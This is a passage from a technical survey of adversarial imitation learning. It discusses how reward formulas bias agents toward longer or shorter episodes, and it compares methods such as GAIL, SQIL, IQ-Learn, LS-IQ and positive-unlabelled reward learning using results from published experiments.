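At a discount of 0.99, the reward in the absorbing state counts 99 times. If the arm finishes as reliably as the expert, the discriminator scores the absorbing state at 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.69 per step for ever. The total reward for finishing is then about 69 instead of 3.4, compared with 10.5 for loitering. For the walking robot, the demonstrations contain no falls, so the absorbing state gets a low score. At D = 0.1, the total reward for falling is -230 instead of -2.3, compared with -69 for staying up. The same procedure corrects both biases without anyone telling the program whether ending is good. Kostrikov and colleagues tried inserting the closed formula for R_T directly, but training was much less stable than when the critic learned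 the value from recorded steps.

In their most telling experiment, they froze an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, so that GAIL's formula gave a constant reward of 0.69 at every step. They then trained a policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Without any demonstrations, the policy reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has learned anything, since part of the score comes from the reward being positive.

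The opposite case used a simulated Kuka arm with three blocks on a table. One task was to reach a given block in as few steps as possible, and the other was to push one block against another. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset supplied 600 demonstrations. With −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely. With the absorbing state it learned quickly, although the demonstrations were noisy and probably suboptimal. The complete method also needed, on average, about a tenth as much interaction with the environment as GAIL, but that gain comes from reusing stored experience.

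Orsini and colleagues later tested the absorbing state on a larger scale. In five of their ten tasks, an episode ends early when the robot falls or drops the pen, so longer episodes go with better behaviour. Without the absorbing state, GAIL's formula, −log(1 − D), did much better than the others on these tasks. Adding the state removed this advantage, and log D then did almost as well as the log-odds, the best formula for synthetic demonstrations. Much of the apparent strength of GAIL's formula on these benchmarks therefore came from survival bias.

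### Are rewards of either sign enough?

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) propose a simpler remedy in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They leave the reward for the end of the episode at zero and use the log-odds as the reward elsewhere, which they call *neutral* because it can be positive or negative.

Their argument assumes an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R for the expert's action in each state. An agent could follow the expert until the last step and then alternate forever between a wrong action and the expert action that undoes it. If wrong actions earn 0, as they roughly do under GAIL's formula, this loop is worth more than finishing at any discount factor above 0.618. At 0.99, the loop is worth about 50R and finishing is worth R. If wrong actions instead earn −R, the loop is worth about −0.5R, and finishing is better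 at every discount factor. Finishing is also better than ending the episode early with a wrong action, because that action earns −R.

The proof assumes that one right action can undo one wrong one, but in the block-lifting task, opening the gripper at the wrong moment can undo twenty good steps. If a wrong action sends the agent back by only three expert steps, each cycle earns −R + 3R, and repeating it forever gives a return of about 49R at a discount of 0.99. A trained discriminator would weaken this incentive, because its score falls for steps that the agent repeats more often than the expert. But it also breaks the proof's assumption that right and wrong actions earn equal and opposite rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues had already noted that it easily tells an untrained agent from the expert, so early in training nearly all log-odds rewards are negative, and the agent learns to end the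 episode.

Jena and colleagues tested their proposal on five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. The other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one ends the episode. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. The table shows success rates, including those of two controls that give a constant reward and ignore the demonstrations.

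| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

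The positive reward failed on every task, as expected from the loitering calculation. The constant penalty solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal is the only way to stop it. The log-odds did best overall, but its lead over log D is small. Each rate comes from 60 test episodes, 20 for each of three training runs, so the lead on the last three tasks is about two, five and seven episodes.

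The weak results for the absorbing state are more informative. All endings lead to the same absorbing state, so the agent collects that state's large reward whichever door it opens. With GAIL's formula and a score of 0.5, that reward is worth about 69. Choosing the wrong door loses only the 0.69 from the last step, so the incentive to pick the right one is about 1% of the total. Jena and colleagues also object that the method requires changes to the environment, but this is less convincing because a program can add the absorbing state to the recorded episodes afterwards. They tested their own on-policy version of the method, not the original off-policy algorithm, so the gaps may be a different size with the original.

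### Eight formulas on six tasks

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tried the neutral reward on standard control tasks and got very different results. The study compared eight reward formulas, using GAIL with PPO, five expert trajectories and five random seeds. The table gives normalised returns for six of the formulas, where 1 is the expert's level.

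| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| D | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| e^D | −0.01 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Log-odds | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| −1/D | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

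Every formula works on HalfCheetah and Reacher, the two tasks whose episodes always run to a fixed length. On the other four, where a fall ends the episode, the formulas that can give negative rewards mostly fail. Termination bias would produce this pattern. The log-odds formula scores nothing on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, so using a reward that can take either sign is not enough by itself.

The failure also depends on the learning algorithm. When Wang replaced PPO with TD3, an off-policy algorithm, the log-odds succeeded on BipedalWalker, while log D still failed.

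Making the reward positive is not enough either. The reward e^D is between 1 and 2.7 at every step, so an agent gets more than a third of the maximum just by staying alive. The formulas D, D² and √D start from zero and did about as well as GAIL's.

Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had imagined. But five of the six tasks could hardly have revealed it, because doing well in them does not end the episode sooner, as it does in the Kuka tasks. In the sixth, BipedalWalker, the episode also ends when the robot reaches the far end of its course, and GAIL's formula still came close to the expert's performance. Together with Orsini and colleagues' results, this evidence favours using both remedies, log-odds rewards and a learned reward for the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues' published pseudocode already combines them, but it remains vulnerable in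 tasks with several kinds of ending.

### Searching for a formula with a language model

Researchers derived most of these formulas by hand from a divergence. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, instead searched for one by trial. They started from GAIL's formula, log D, the log-odds and FAIRL. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received pairs of formulas as code, with their scores, and wrote new ones intended to improve on both. The program trained a policy with each candidate on SpaceInvaders, from a set of simplified Atari games called MinAtar, and measured how far the policy's behaviour was from the expert's by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the effort needed to rearrange one distribution into the other. The best candidates went into the next round. The search tested 200 formulas in three hours and ended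 with

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sigmoid}(x)\,[\tanh(x)+1] = \frac{D^3}{D^2+(1-D)^2},$$

where x is again the log-odds, and the second form follows by substitution. For D = 0.75, 0.50 and 0.17 it pays 0.68, 0.25 and 0.007. On SpaceInvaders it cut the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the normalised return by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the four starting formulas.

Chirra and colleagues then tested the formula, which they call DAIL, on two other MinAtar games and five simulated robots, with 10 demonstrations and 16 random seeds. It clearly beat all four older formulas on the games. On the robots, its mean was significantly higher, though its median was slightly below that of the log-odds. It also beat GAIL on SpaceInvaders with A2C, a learning algorithm not used in the search.

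DAIL's advantage over GAIL depends on how the discriminator is regularised. With a gradient penalty, DAIL scored 0.66 against GAIL's 0.52 on Asterix and 1.01 against 0.85 on Breakout. Averaged over all three games, DAIL led 0.80 to 0.32 with spectral normalisation and 0.96 to 0.76 with weight decay, while GAIL led 0.85 to 0.80 without regularisation and 0.73 to 0.61 with a bonus for uncertain discriminator outputs.

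Chirra and colleagues' explanation is that DAIL gives almost no reward for behaviour close to random. During training, most log-odds lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2, where the policy was acting more or less randomly. At −2, GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.13 and DAIL's gives 0.002. When the researchers tested the two factors of DAIL's formula separately, each did worse than the product, and sigmoid(x), which is D, did worst. A second search on SpaceInvaders produced similar curves, and a search on Breakout found DAIL again among its top five.

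The shape also weakens survival bias. In the loitering example, DAIL gives a total reward of about 1.2 for finishing in five steps and 0.12 for loitering for ever at D = 0.1, so finishing is better. But the reward is never negative, and an agent that can loiter for ever at D = 0.5 would receive a total of 25. The experiments don't test this case, because episodes on the robot tasks had a fixed length of 1,000 steps, which removes the bias, and in the three games staying alive generally helps the score. The formula also doesn't correspond to a valid divergence, so it lacks the usual theoretical guarantee that the policy will converge to the expert's behaviour.

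### Recognising the bias in practice

Recent systems still build a preference for longer or shorter episodes into the reward, sometimes on purpose. The robot dog of Lessa and colleagues receives a style reward of max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²) per step, where D is a score with targets of 1 and −1 instead of a probability. This reward is never negative, so it favours longer episodes, which suits a robot that should stay on its feet.

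*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) uses log-odds rewards for simulated drivers. The discriminator usually classifies correctly, so the average reward is negative, which can make ending the episode attractive. The paper adds an offset to each step's reward to encourage survival, and adapts it during training because rewards fall as the discriminator becomes more accurate. According to the paper, the offset does not alter the optimal behaviour with respect to the discriminator. That holds for episodes of equal length, but when lengths differ, the offset encourages survival because it can change which episode earns more.

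Episode length is the easiest sign to monitor. In Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, agents with the positive reward always ran to the time limit. In GoToDoor, agents trained on log D finished sooner than those trained on the log-odds but succeeded less often. A team can also repeat the Hopper experiment on its own task by freezing the discriminator at 0.5, which shows what score the policy can reach without learning from the demonstrations.

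*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a test for bias towards longer or shorter episodes. The test has three states and lasts at most ten steps. The agent can move back and forth between the first two states or step into the third, which ends the episode. The test comes in two versions. In EarlyTerm+, every state has a true reward of +1, so the expert keeps going. In EarlyTerm−, every state has a true reward of −1, so the expert leaves as soon as possible. The imitation method is given only the expert's demonstrations. An unbiased method should do well on both versions, while a biased one does well on only one.

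Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL with mostly default settings and 15 random seeds. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. Two papers reporting results for "GAIL" may therefore have used implementations with opposite biases. EarlyTerm has only one way to end, so it would not reveal the weakness that the absorbing state showed in GoToDoor. A team whose task can end in failure as well as success also needs a test with a wrong exit.

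## Using fixed rewards of one and zero

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), the method of Reddy and colleagues, works without the trained discriminator that every reward formula in the previous section needs. It assigns a fixed reward of 1 to demonstrated steps and 0 to the agent's own steps, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains directly on these rewards.

### Three changes to Q-learning

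SQIL builds on soft Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm. A network Q(s,a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s, and the agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q. If two actions are worth 5 and 2, the agent takes the better one 95% of the time. The value of a state is a softened maximum over its actions, here 5.05:

$$V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a).$$

Reddy and colleagues make three changes to this algorithm. They put the demonstrations into the replay buffer before training, with a reward of 1 on every step, and never delete them. They give every new step the agent records a reward of 0. They draw half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half from the agent's steps.

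Training lowers the *squared soft Bellman error*, the gap between the network's estimate for a step and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For a set of steps 𝒟 that all carry the reward r, it is

$$\delta^2(\mathcal{D},r)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal{D}}\Big(Q(s,a)-\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big]\Big)^2,$$

and SQIL minimises

$$\delta^2(\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}},1)+\lambda\,\delta^2(\mathcal{D}_{\text{agent}},0).$$

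The weight λ is 1 by default. When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, the sum over actions is intractable, so soft actor-critic replaces soft Q-learning.

### How value reaches states the expert never visited

Suppose the demonstrations end with the arm holding the block up indefinitely. Each of those steps earns 1, so with a discount of 0.99 they are worth about 100. Now the gripper is a centimetre to the left of the expert's path. Moving back earns 0 itself, but it leads to a state worth 100, so its Q value is 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99. From two steps away, the way back is worth about 98. Drifting off for good is worth 0. (These figures ignore the bonus for randomness and the zeros that the agent's own lifts will later add.)

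The arm can learn this without reaching a demonstrated state exactly, because the positive rewards are in the buffer and the network generalizes their value to similar states.

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect in *IQ-Learn*, using a task with three states and 100 steps. The single demonstration goes from the first state to the second, but the same opening action leads to a third state half the time. The demonstration never enters that third state, from which one action leads back. The cloned policy had not learned that action and averaged a reward of 54, while SQIL reached the maximum of 100.

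### Cloning with a penalty on implied rewards

Reddy and colleagues derive SQIL from behavioural cloning. If a Q network defines the policy, the cloning loss for a demonstrated step is −log π(a|s) = V(s) − Q(s,a). This loss does not include the next state, so training can raise the value of demonstrated actions regardless of where they lead, and the values in states outside the demonstrations are arbitrary.

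Any Q network also implies a reward, which is what remains of its estimate after subtracting the value of the next state:

$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s').$$

Reddy and colleagues add a penalty λR² on every step, both the expert's and the agent's. This expresses a preference for rewards that are zero in most places, and it brings the next state into the loss. Completing the square for a demonstrated step gives

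$$V(s)-Q(s,a)+\lambda R^2=\lambda\Big(R-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big)^2+\big[V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big]-\frac{1}{4\lambda}.$$

With λ = ½, the squared term pulls the implied reward of a demonstrated step towards 1. Only the penalty applies to the agent's steps, and it pulls their implied reward towards 0. SQIL uses these two values as its fixed rewards. If γ = 1, the remaining terms, in square brackets, cancel along each demonstration except for V(s₀), the value of the initial state.

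Reddy and colleagues call penalised cloning and SQIL equivalent, but SQIL drops the initial-state term, and a discount below 1 would leave further terms uncancelled. The derivation explains the rewards of one and zero, but SQIL's results depend on departing from it. On a simulated moon-landing task with unfamiliar starting positions, penalised cloning succeeded in 66% of episodes and SQIL in 89%.

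### Why the reward for expert behaviour falls to one half

In the block-lifting example, the arm's own successes diluted the fixed reward for a raised block. Once the agent acts exactly like the expert, each step carries a 1 in one half of the batch and a 0 in the other, and a network trained on squared error settles on the average, 0.5. More generally, the average label of a pair is

$$\frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_E(s,a)+\lambda\,p_\pi(s,a)},$$

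where p_π now describes everything in the agent's half of the buffer. With λ = 1 this is the output D\* of a perfect discriminator. SQIL's average rewards therefore follow the same course as GAIL's scores in the three-state example and end at 0.50 everywhere, although nobody has trained a classifier.

The expert's actions still earn more than others, but soft Q-learning trades off reward against randomness, so smaller rewards make the policy more random. If the gap in value between a right and a wrong action shrinks from 3 to 1.5, the probability of choosing the right one falls from 95% to 82%. Reddy and colleagues found that the decay did no harm as long as they stopped training when the loss reached its minimum.

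They also give 1/(1 + λ) as the lowest value the effective reward can reach while the agent takes a step no more often than the expert. They recommend the default λ of 1, but used 0.01 for a car-racing game and one millionth for the moon landing. These settings give lower limits of 0.99 and 0.999999, so the reward barely decayed in the two experiments that best support the method.

### Racing and landing from an unfamiliar start

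Both experiments test whether the agent can return to the expert's behaviour. In Car Racing, the agent sees only images. The 20 demonstrations all begin with the car pointing along the track, but Reddy and colleagues turned it by 90 degrees for training. In Lunar Lander, they started the craft from a position absent from all 100 demonstrations. The table gives average rewards for Car Racing and success rates for Lunar Lander.

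| Method | Car Racing, changed start | Car Racing, usual start | Lunar Lander, changed start | Lunar Lander, usual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −21 | −68 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Cloning | −45 | 698 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| GAIL with absorbing state | −97 | −66 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| GAIL without it | −91 | −34 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| SQIL | 375 | 704 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Expert | 480 | 704 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

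From the changed start, the car trained by cloning tended to drive straight ahead into the grass. The car trained with SQIL made a tight turn through the grass, straightened up on the track and drove on as the expert does. From the usual start, cloning did as well as SQIL.

The comparison with GAIL on Car Racing is less informative because it doesn't show how much better fixed rewards are than a working discriminator. GAIL did little or no better than random actions, even from the usual start, where cloning alone was enough. Reddy and colleagues ran both methods on the same Q-learning algorithm and attribute GAIL's failure to the difficulty of training a discriminator on images.

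On Lunar Lander, they also tested SQIL from the changed start with parts removed one at a time. Without the agent's own steps (λ = 0), success fell from 0.89 to 0.12, even though the full method gave those steps a weight of only one millionth. So small a weight may have been enough because no other data constrain the values away from the demonstrations. Success fell to 0.41 with the discount set to zero, so that no value passes between states, and to 0.47 when the extra steps were collected with random actions instead of the current policy. From the usual start, all these versions scored between 0.82 and 0.87, so these parts matter mainly when the agent has to recover.

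SQIL also beat cloning and the repaired GAIL on three Atari games played from images (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders). But GAIL without the repair beat SQIL on Breakout and equalled it on Space Invaders. In both games, losing a life counted as the end of an episode, so GAIL's always-positive reward favoured staying alive, which these games require. On Lunar Lander, success means landing, which ends the episode. The unrepaired GAIL used the always-negative log D there, and the resulting bias towards ending the episode again suited the task.

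On the simulated Humanoid and HalfCheetah, which have continuous actions, SQIL outperformed cloning and did about as well as GAIL. For these tasks, Reddy and colleagues took SQIL's score from its best ten consecutive training episodes and the other scores from published results. The Lunar Lander figures also come from each method's best 100 consecutive episodes during training. A method that peaks and then deteriorates would score well on either measure.

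### Whether SQIL matches the expert's visits

Reddy and colleagues did not prove that SQIL would reproduce the expert's occupancy measure, even with unlimited demonstrations. Later researchers proved such results for methods closely related to SQIL, but found reasons to doubt SQIL itself.

Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, analyses a reward of 1 for every state-action pair that appears in the demonstrations and 0 for all others. The agent also earns 1 when its own steps match the demonstrations, so the reward does not decay. Ciosek first proves that, with enough demonstrations, few of the expert's pairs are missing from the data, so the expert would earn close to 1 per step and a fully trained agent must earn at least as much. He then proves that an agent earning close to 1 per step agrees with the expert over long stretches, and that the longer they agree,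 the closer the agent's frequency of visits to each state-action pair gets to the expert's.

The number of recorded steps that guarantees a gap of at most η between the two distributions is

$$N\ge\max\{800\,|S|,\;450\log(2/\delta)\}\;\tau^3\,\eta^{-2}.$$

Here |S| is the number of states, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and τ is the mixing time, roughly how many steps it takes before the starting position stops mattering. For 100 states, a mixing time of 10 and a gap of 0.1, this comes to eight billion steps. The theorem supports the principle but doesn't help decide how many demonstrations to record.

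It also requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. If the expert approaches the block from the left in half the demonstrations and from the right in the rest, a policy that always goes left earns 1 at every step but doesn't match the expert's visits. Ciosek points out that no fixed reward can solve this in general, because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

SQIL's decay works against this failure. If the agent always goes left, the average label on the left falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33 while the label on the right stays near 1, so the agent has a reason to try the right. But the average labels then keep changing. Garg and colleagues object that the reward in any one batch depends on which half of the batch a step came from, not on how often the expert and agent take it. The solution shifts with the sampling, so SQIL has no unique point to converge to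 and can become unstable near the end of training.

*Of Moments and Matching* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It introduces AdRIL, which rewards demonstrated steps with 1 and gives a small negative reward to steps from the agent's earlier rounds. In this framework, SQIL is the degenerate case in which the discriminator never changes. As a result, SQIL has no guarantees on the quality of the result and needs early stopping. In the paper's tests on simulated robots, AdRIL's performance did not collapse during training but SQIL's did, which would not be visible in scores taken from the best stretch of training.

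### Reading the reward off the value function

Garg and colleagues keep SQIL's single Q network but do not fix the rewards in advance. Their method, IQ-Learn, computes the implied reward r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′) and chooses Q to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[r-\frac{r^2}{4\alpha}\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

The first part raises the implied reward on demonstrated steps, and the squared term, weighted by α, keeps that reward from growing without limit. The last part equals the current policy's expected reward, including its bonus for randomness. The objective therefore expresses the central comparison in inverse reinforcement learning, the expert's reward minus the agent's, in terms of one function. It has a single solution, and training needs no adversary.

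This is close to the penalised cloning from which Reddy and colleagues derived SQIL, but with the initial-state term restored. That term seemed to worsen performance on Lunar Lander. Garg and colleagues found that training directly on initial states makes the network overfit to them, so they replace V(s₀) with an average of V(s) − γV(s′) over stored steps, which has the same expected value. The worse performance on Lunar Lander may have come from how the term was estimated rather than from the term itself.

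On Atari games with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn's normalised scores were three to seven times those of earlier methods such as SQIL. IQ-Learn scored 320 on Breakout, where the expert scored 376, and 807 on Space Invaders, where the expert scored 823. With one demonstration of the simulated Humanoid, it scored 5,227 and the expert 5,313, while GAIL scored 233 and Discriminator-Actor-Critic scored 381. Garg and colleagues did not find SQIL competitive on the simulated robots with one demonstration, but they did not report its scores.

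On Hopper, the correlation between implied and true rewards was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. The correlation is between totals over whole episodes, and Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so part of the agreement may reflect only how long the robot stayed up. On Pong, IQ-Learn's correlation was 0.67.

### Fixed rewards of plus and minus one

The published theory of IQ-Learn penalises only the expert's implied rewards. For continuous control, Garg and colleagues also penalised the agent's, because training was more stable. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what this practical version optimises, and arrived back at fixed rewards. If α is now the share of expert data and c the strength of the penalty, training pulls the implied rewards towards

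$$r_{\max}=\frac{1}{2\alpha c}\ \text{ for the expert},\qquad r_{\min}=-\frac{1}{2(1-\alpha)c}\ \text{ for the agent}.$$

With equal shares of expert and agent data and c = 1, these rewards are +1 and −1. Apart from a bonus for randomness, training on them minimises the χ² divergence between the expert's behaviour and an equal mixture of expert and agent behaviour. This divergence never exceeds ½, so the rewards stay bounded. Because r_min is always negative, it can never equal the reward of 0 that SQIL gives the agent.

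The best reward under this scheme is (p_E − p_π)/(p_E + p_π), or 2D\* − 1. SQIL's average reward is D\*, which differs only by a factor of two and a constant. In a task that never ends, the constant has no effect and the factor changes only the weight given to randomness, but in a task whose episodes can end, the constant determines whether a longer episode earns more total reward.

### Terminal rewards

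SQIL gives the end of a demonstration a value of zero. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the method is insensitive to this choice because it works both in tasks where ending the episode is bad, such as walking, and in tasks where success requires ending it, such as landing. However, they did not vary the terminal reward, and such a change may have affected GAIL in their own experiments. GAIL's success rate on Lunar Lander from the changed start was 0.67 with the absorbing state and 0.98 without it, although the reward formula may also have differed.

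Using labels of 1 for expert steps and 0 for others as rewards could also cause a problem. Jena and colleagues argue that, under these rewards, an agent does better to undo and repeat a good step forever than to finish the task. The decay weakens the incentive to loop because the agent's repetitions lower the average label. On Lunar Lander, λ was too small for the decay to have this effect, yet SQIL still landed. So either the loop is not always available or training does not always find it, but one landing task is weak evidence for a general claim.

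Al-Hafez and colleagues set the terminal value to the value of staying in the absorbing state for ever, rather than to zero. This is r_max/(1 − γ) when the expert ended the episode and r_min/(1 − γ) when the agent did. With rewards of ±1 and a discount of 0.99, these values are +100 and −100. A fall that appears in no demonstration gets −100. If the agent finishes the task as often as the expert, the two values average to zero, as the divergence requires.

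Al-Hafez and colleagues tested this on a task in which a point must move to a target in the middle of a square while avoiding a region that ends the episode. The expert never enters that region. IQ-Learn, which also assigns a value of zero to the end of an episode, did not reach the target consistently until they corrected the terminal value. One version of IQ-Learn also did poorly on Hopper, Walker and the simulated humanoid Atlas, where episodes often end in a fall, but did better on Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes nearly always run to the time limit. The researchers suspect that the terminal value is the cause here too.

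Their complete method, LS-IQ, matched or beat SQIL, IQ-Learn and GAIL on the simulated robots with between 1 and 25 demonstrations. Besides changing the terminal value, LS-IQ replaces the learned target for every demonstrated step with the highest possible value, here 100. This replacement alone raised performance significantly, though its designers say they do not yet understand why. The results cast doubt on the claim of insensitivity, but they do not measure how much SQIL itself loses.

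LS-IQ can also learn without the expert's actions, which SQIL needs because Q takes an action as input. A second network learns from the agent's experience which action leads from one state to the next, then predicts the expert's missing actions. LS-IQ performed similarly with predicted and recorded actions.

### Rewards computed once from the demonstrations

SQIL fixes the labels, but its average reward still depends on what the agent does. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019), published at about the same time, fixes the reward itself. It starts with a network f whose weights are random and never change. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce the output of f on the expert's state-action pairs. On pairs like the expert's, the prediction is good. Elsewhere it has had no training and is usually poor. The reward is

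$$r(s,a)=\exp\!\big(-\sigma\,\lVert\hat f(s,a)-f(s,a)\rVert^2\big).$$

With σ = 1, squared errors of 0.1 and 1 give rewards of 0.90 and 0.37. This reward is a gradual version of Ciosek's, and the two are the same when there are finitely many states. The calculation uses no agent data, so the reward stays fixed while the policy trains. The method also computes a separate reward for the end of an episode instead of assuming it is zero.

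This reward gives little guidance far from the demonstrations. Squared errors of 10 and 12 both produce almost no reward, so the agent gets almost no signal that one is nearer. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) identifies this as a weakness when the starting policy is far from the expert. It addresses the problem by estimating the agent's distribution along with the expert's, which encourages exploration early in training but means the reward no longer depends on the demonstrations alone. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that performance also suffers when expert data are sparse.

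A reward for resembling some expert step also ignores how often the expert takes that step. In the three-state example, the expert visits A, B and C, so all three would earn close to 1. An agent that spent all its time in A would therefore do as well as one that matched the expert's time shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) also derives its reward offline, but from the Wasserstein distance between the agent's and the expert's state-action distributions, which does take frequency into account. For the agent that stays in A, this distance is the 0.4 of its time that would have to move to B and C, weighted by how far it moves. GAIL-style methods can use the same distance by training a discriminator whose score is constrained to change gradually. Dadashi and colleagues work directly with the movement needed to match the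 two distributions, so they need no discriminator.

They report that the method recovers expert behaviour on a range of simulated robots with little tuning and few interactions. They also measured how far the policy's behaviour remained from the expert's. This tests imitation more directly than the task's return does, because a policy can earn the expert's return while moving differently.

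## Treating the agent's experience as unlabelled

A reward computed from the demonstrations alone makes no use of the information in the agent's attempts, while a discriminator that labels every attempt negative is trained to reject the successful ones too. *Positive-unlabelled learning* is classification for data in which some positives are labelled and everything else is an unlabelled mix of positives and negatives. Medical records are a typical case, since they list some of a patient's diagnoses and omit others. Xu and Denil's method, PURL, applies this approach to reward learning by treating the agent's attempts as unlabelled.

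### What false negatives cost

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) uses *false negatives* to mean successful attempts that the discriminator learns to reject, and measures the harm they cause. The agent follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key" in BabyAI, a simulated grid world with coloured objects. The discriminator reads the instruction and the whole episode, and the agent receives one reward at the end.

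The diagnostic, *oracle filtering*, uses the environment's true reward to remove successful episodes from the discriminator's negative examples. The agent never receives the true reward. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The full set contains as many demonstrations as cloning needed to pass 99% success, which was between 125,000 and 354,000 depending on the task. The small set is 1/64 of that size.

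| Method | GoToLocal, small | GoToLocal, full | PickupLoc, small | PickupLoc, full | PutNextLocal, small | PutNextLocal, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 67.3 | 99.9 | 65.2 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 99.9 |
| GAIL | 52.3 | 98.7 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 26.9 | 94.9 |
| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 66.7 | 97.4 |
| Fake conditioning | 98.9 | 99.8 | 96.5 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 99.3 |

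With about 2,000 demonstrations of GoToLocal, filtering alone raised GAIL's success rate from 52% to 99.5%. Filtering helped less on PutNextLocal, where the agent must put one object next to another. This means false negatives were not the only difficulty in that task.

Żołna and colleagues propose *fake conditioning*, a remedy that doesn't need the true reward. It keeps the agent's episodes as negative examples but pairs each with a different instruction. An episode that ends at the yellow key almost certainly fails at "go to the red ball", so the negative label is now correct. A second discriminator learns to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones, in case the swapped instructions are too easy to spot. The method needs many possible goals, so for a task with only one, the team had to train the agent on a wider family of tasks that included it.

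Earlier remedies were heuristics. One ended an episode once the agent was doing well, so that fewer successful states reached the discriminator. Another, AGILE, dropped the highest-scoring states from the negative examples. Both depend on guessing which attempts succeeded. Positive-unlabelled learning instead corrects the average error, without classifying individual attempts.

### Estimating the error on failures

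Let p_E be the distribution of states in the demonstrations, p_π the distribution in the agent's data, and p_F the distribution in the agent's failures. If a share η of the agent's states are successes, and these look like the expert's, then

$$p_\pi = \eta\,p_E + (1-\eta)\,p_F.$$

The aim is a discriminator with a low average loss, or *risk*, on successes and failures together:

$$R = \eta R_E^{+} + (1-\eta)R_F^{-}.$$

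The plus sign marks a loss computed with the label "success" and the minus sign a loss computed with the label "failure". Nobody has marked the failures, so a program can't compute R_F⁻ directly. But it can label all the agent's states "failure" and compute the average loss R_π⁻. By the first equation, this loss has one part from the hidden successes and one from the real failures:

$$R_\pi^{-} = \eta R_E^{-} + (1-\eta)R_F^{-}.$$

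Here R_E⁻ is the loss on demonstrated states under the deliberately wrong label "failure". It stands in for the loss on the hidden successes. Solving for the last term and substituting it into the risk gives

$$R_{PU} = \eta R_E^{+} + \big(R_\pi^{-}-\eta R_E^{-}\big).$$

The bracket estimates the error on failures without identifying any of them.

Suppose the class prior is 0.5, the loss is the zero-one loss, which counts 1 for every wrong answer, and the discriminator classifies 90% of expert states and 60% of agent states as successes. With all agent states labelled "failure", the error on them is 0.6. The hidden successes should account for 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of this, which leaves 0.15 for the real failures. Failures make up half of the agent's data, so the discriminator misclassifies about 30% of them. Misclassified expert states add 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, for a total risk of 0.20.

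### When the estimate falls below zero

If the discriminator accepts 100% of expert states and 30% of agent states, the bracketed term is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, but an error cannot be negative. If half of the agent's states looked like the expert's, a discriminator that accepts all such states would accept at least half of the agent's. Either the discriminator has memorised the demonstrations, or the true share of successes is below 0.5.

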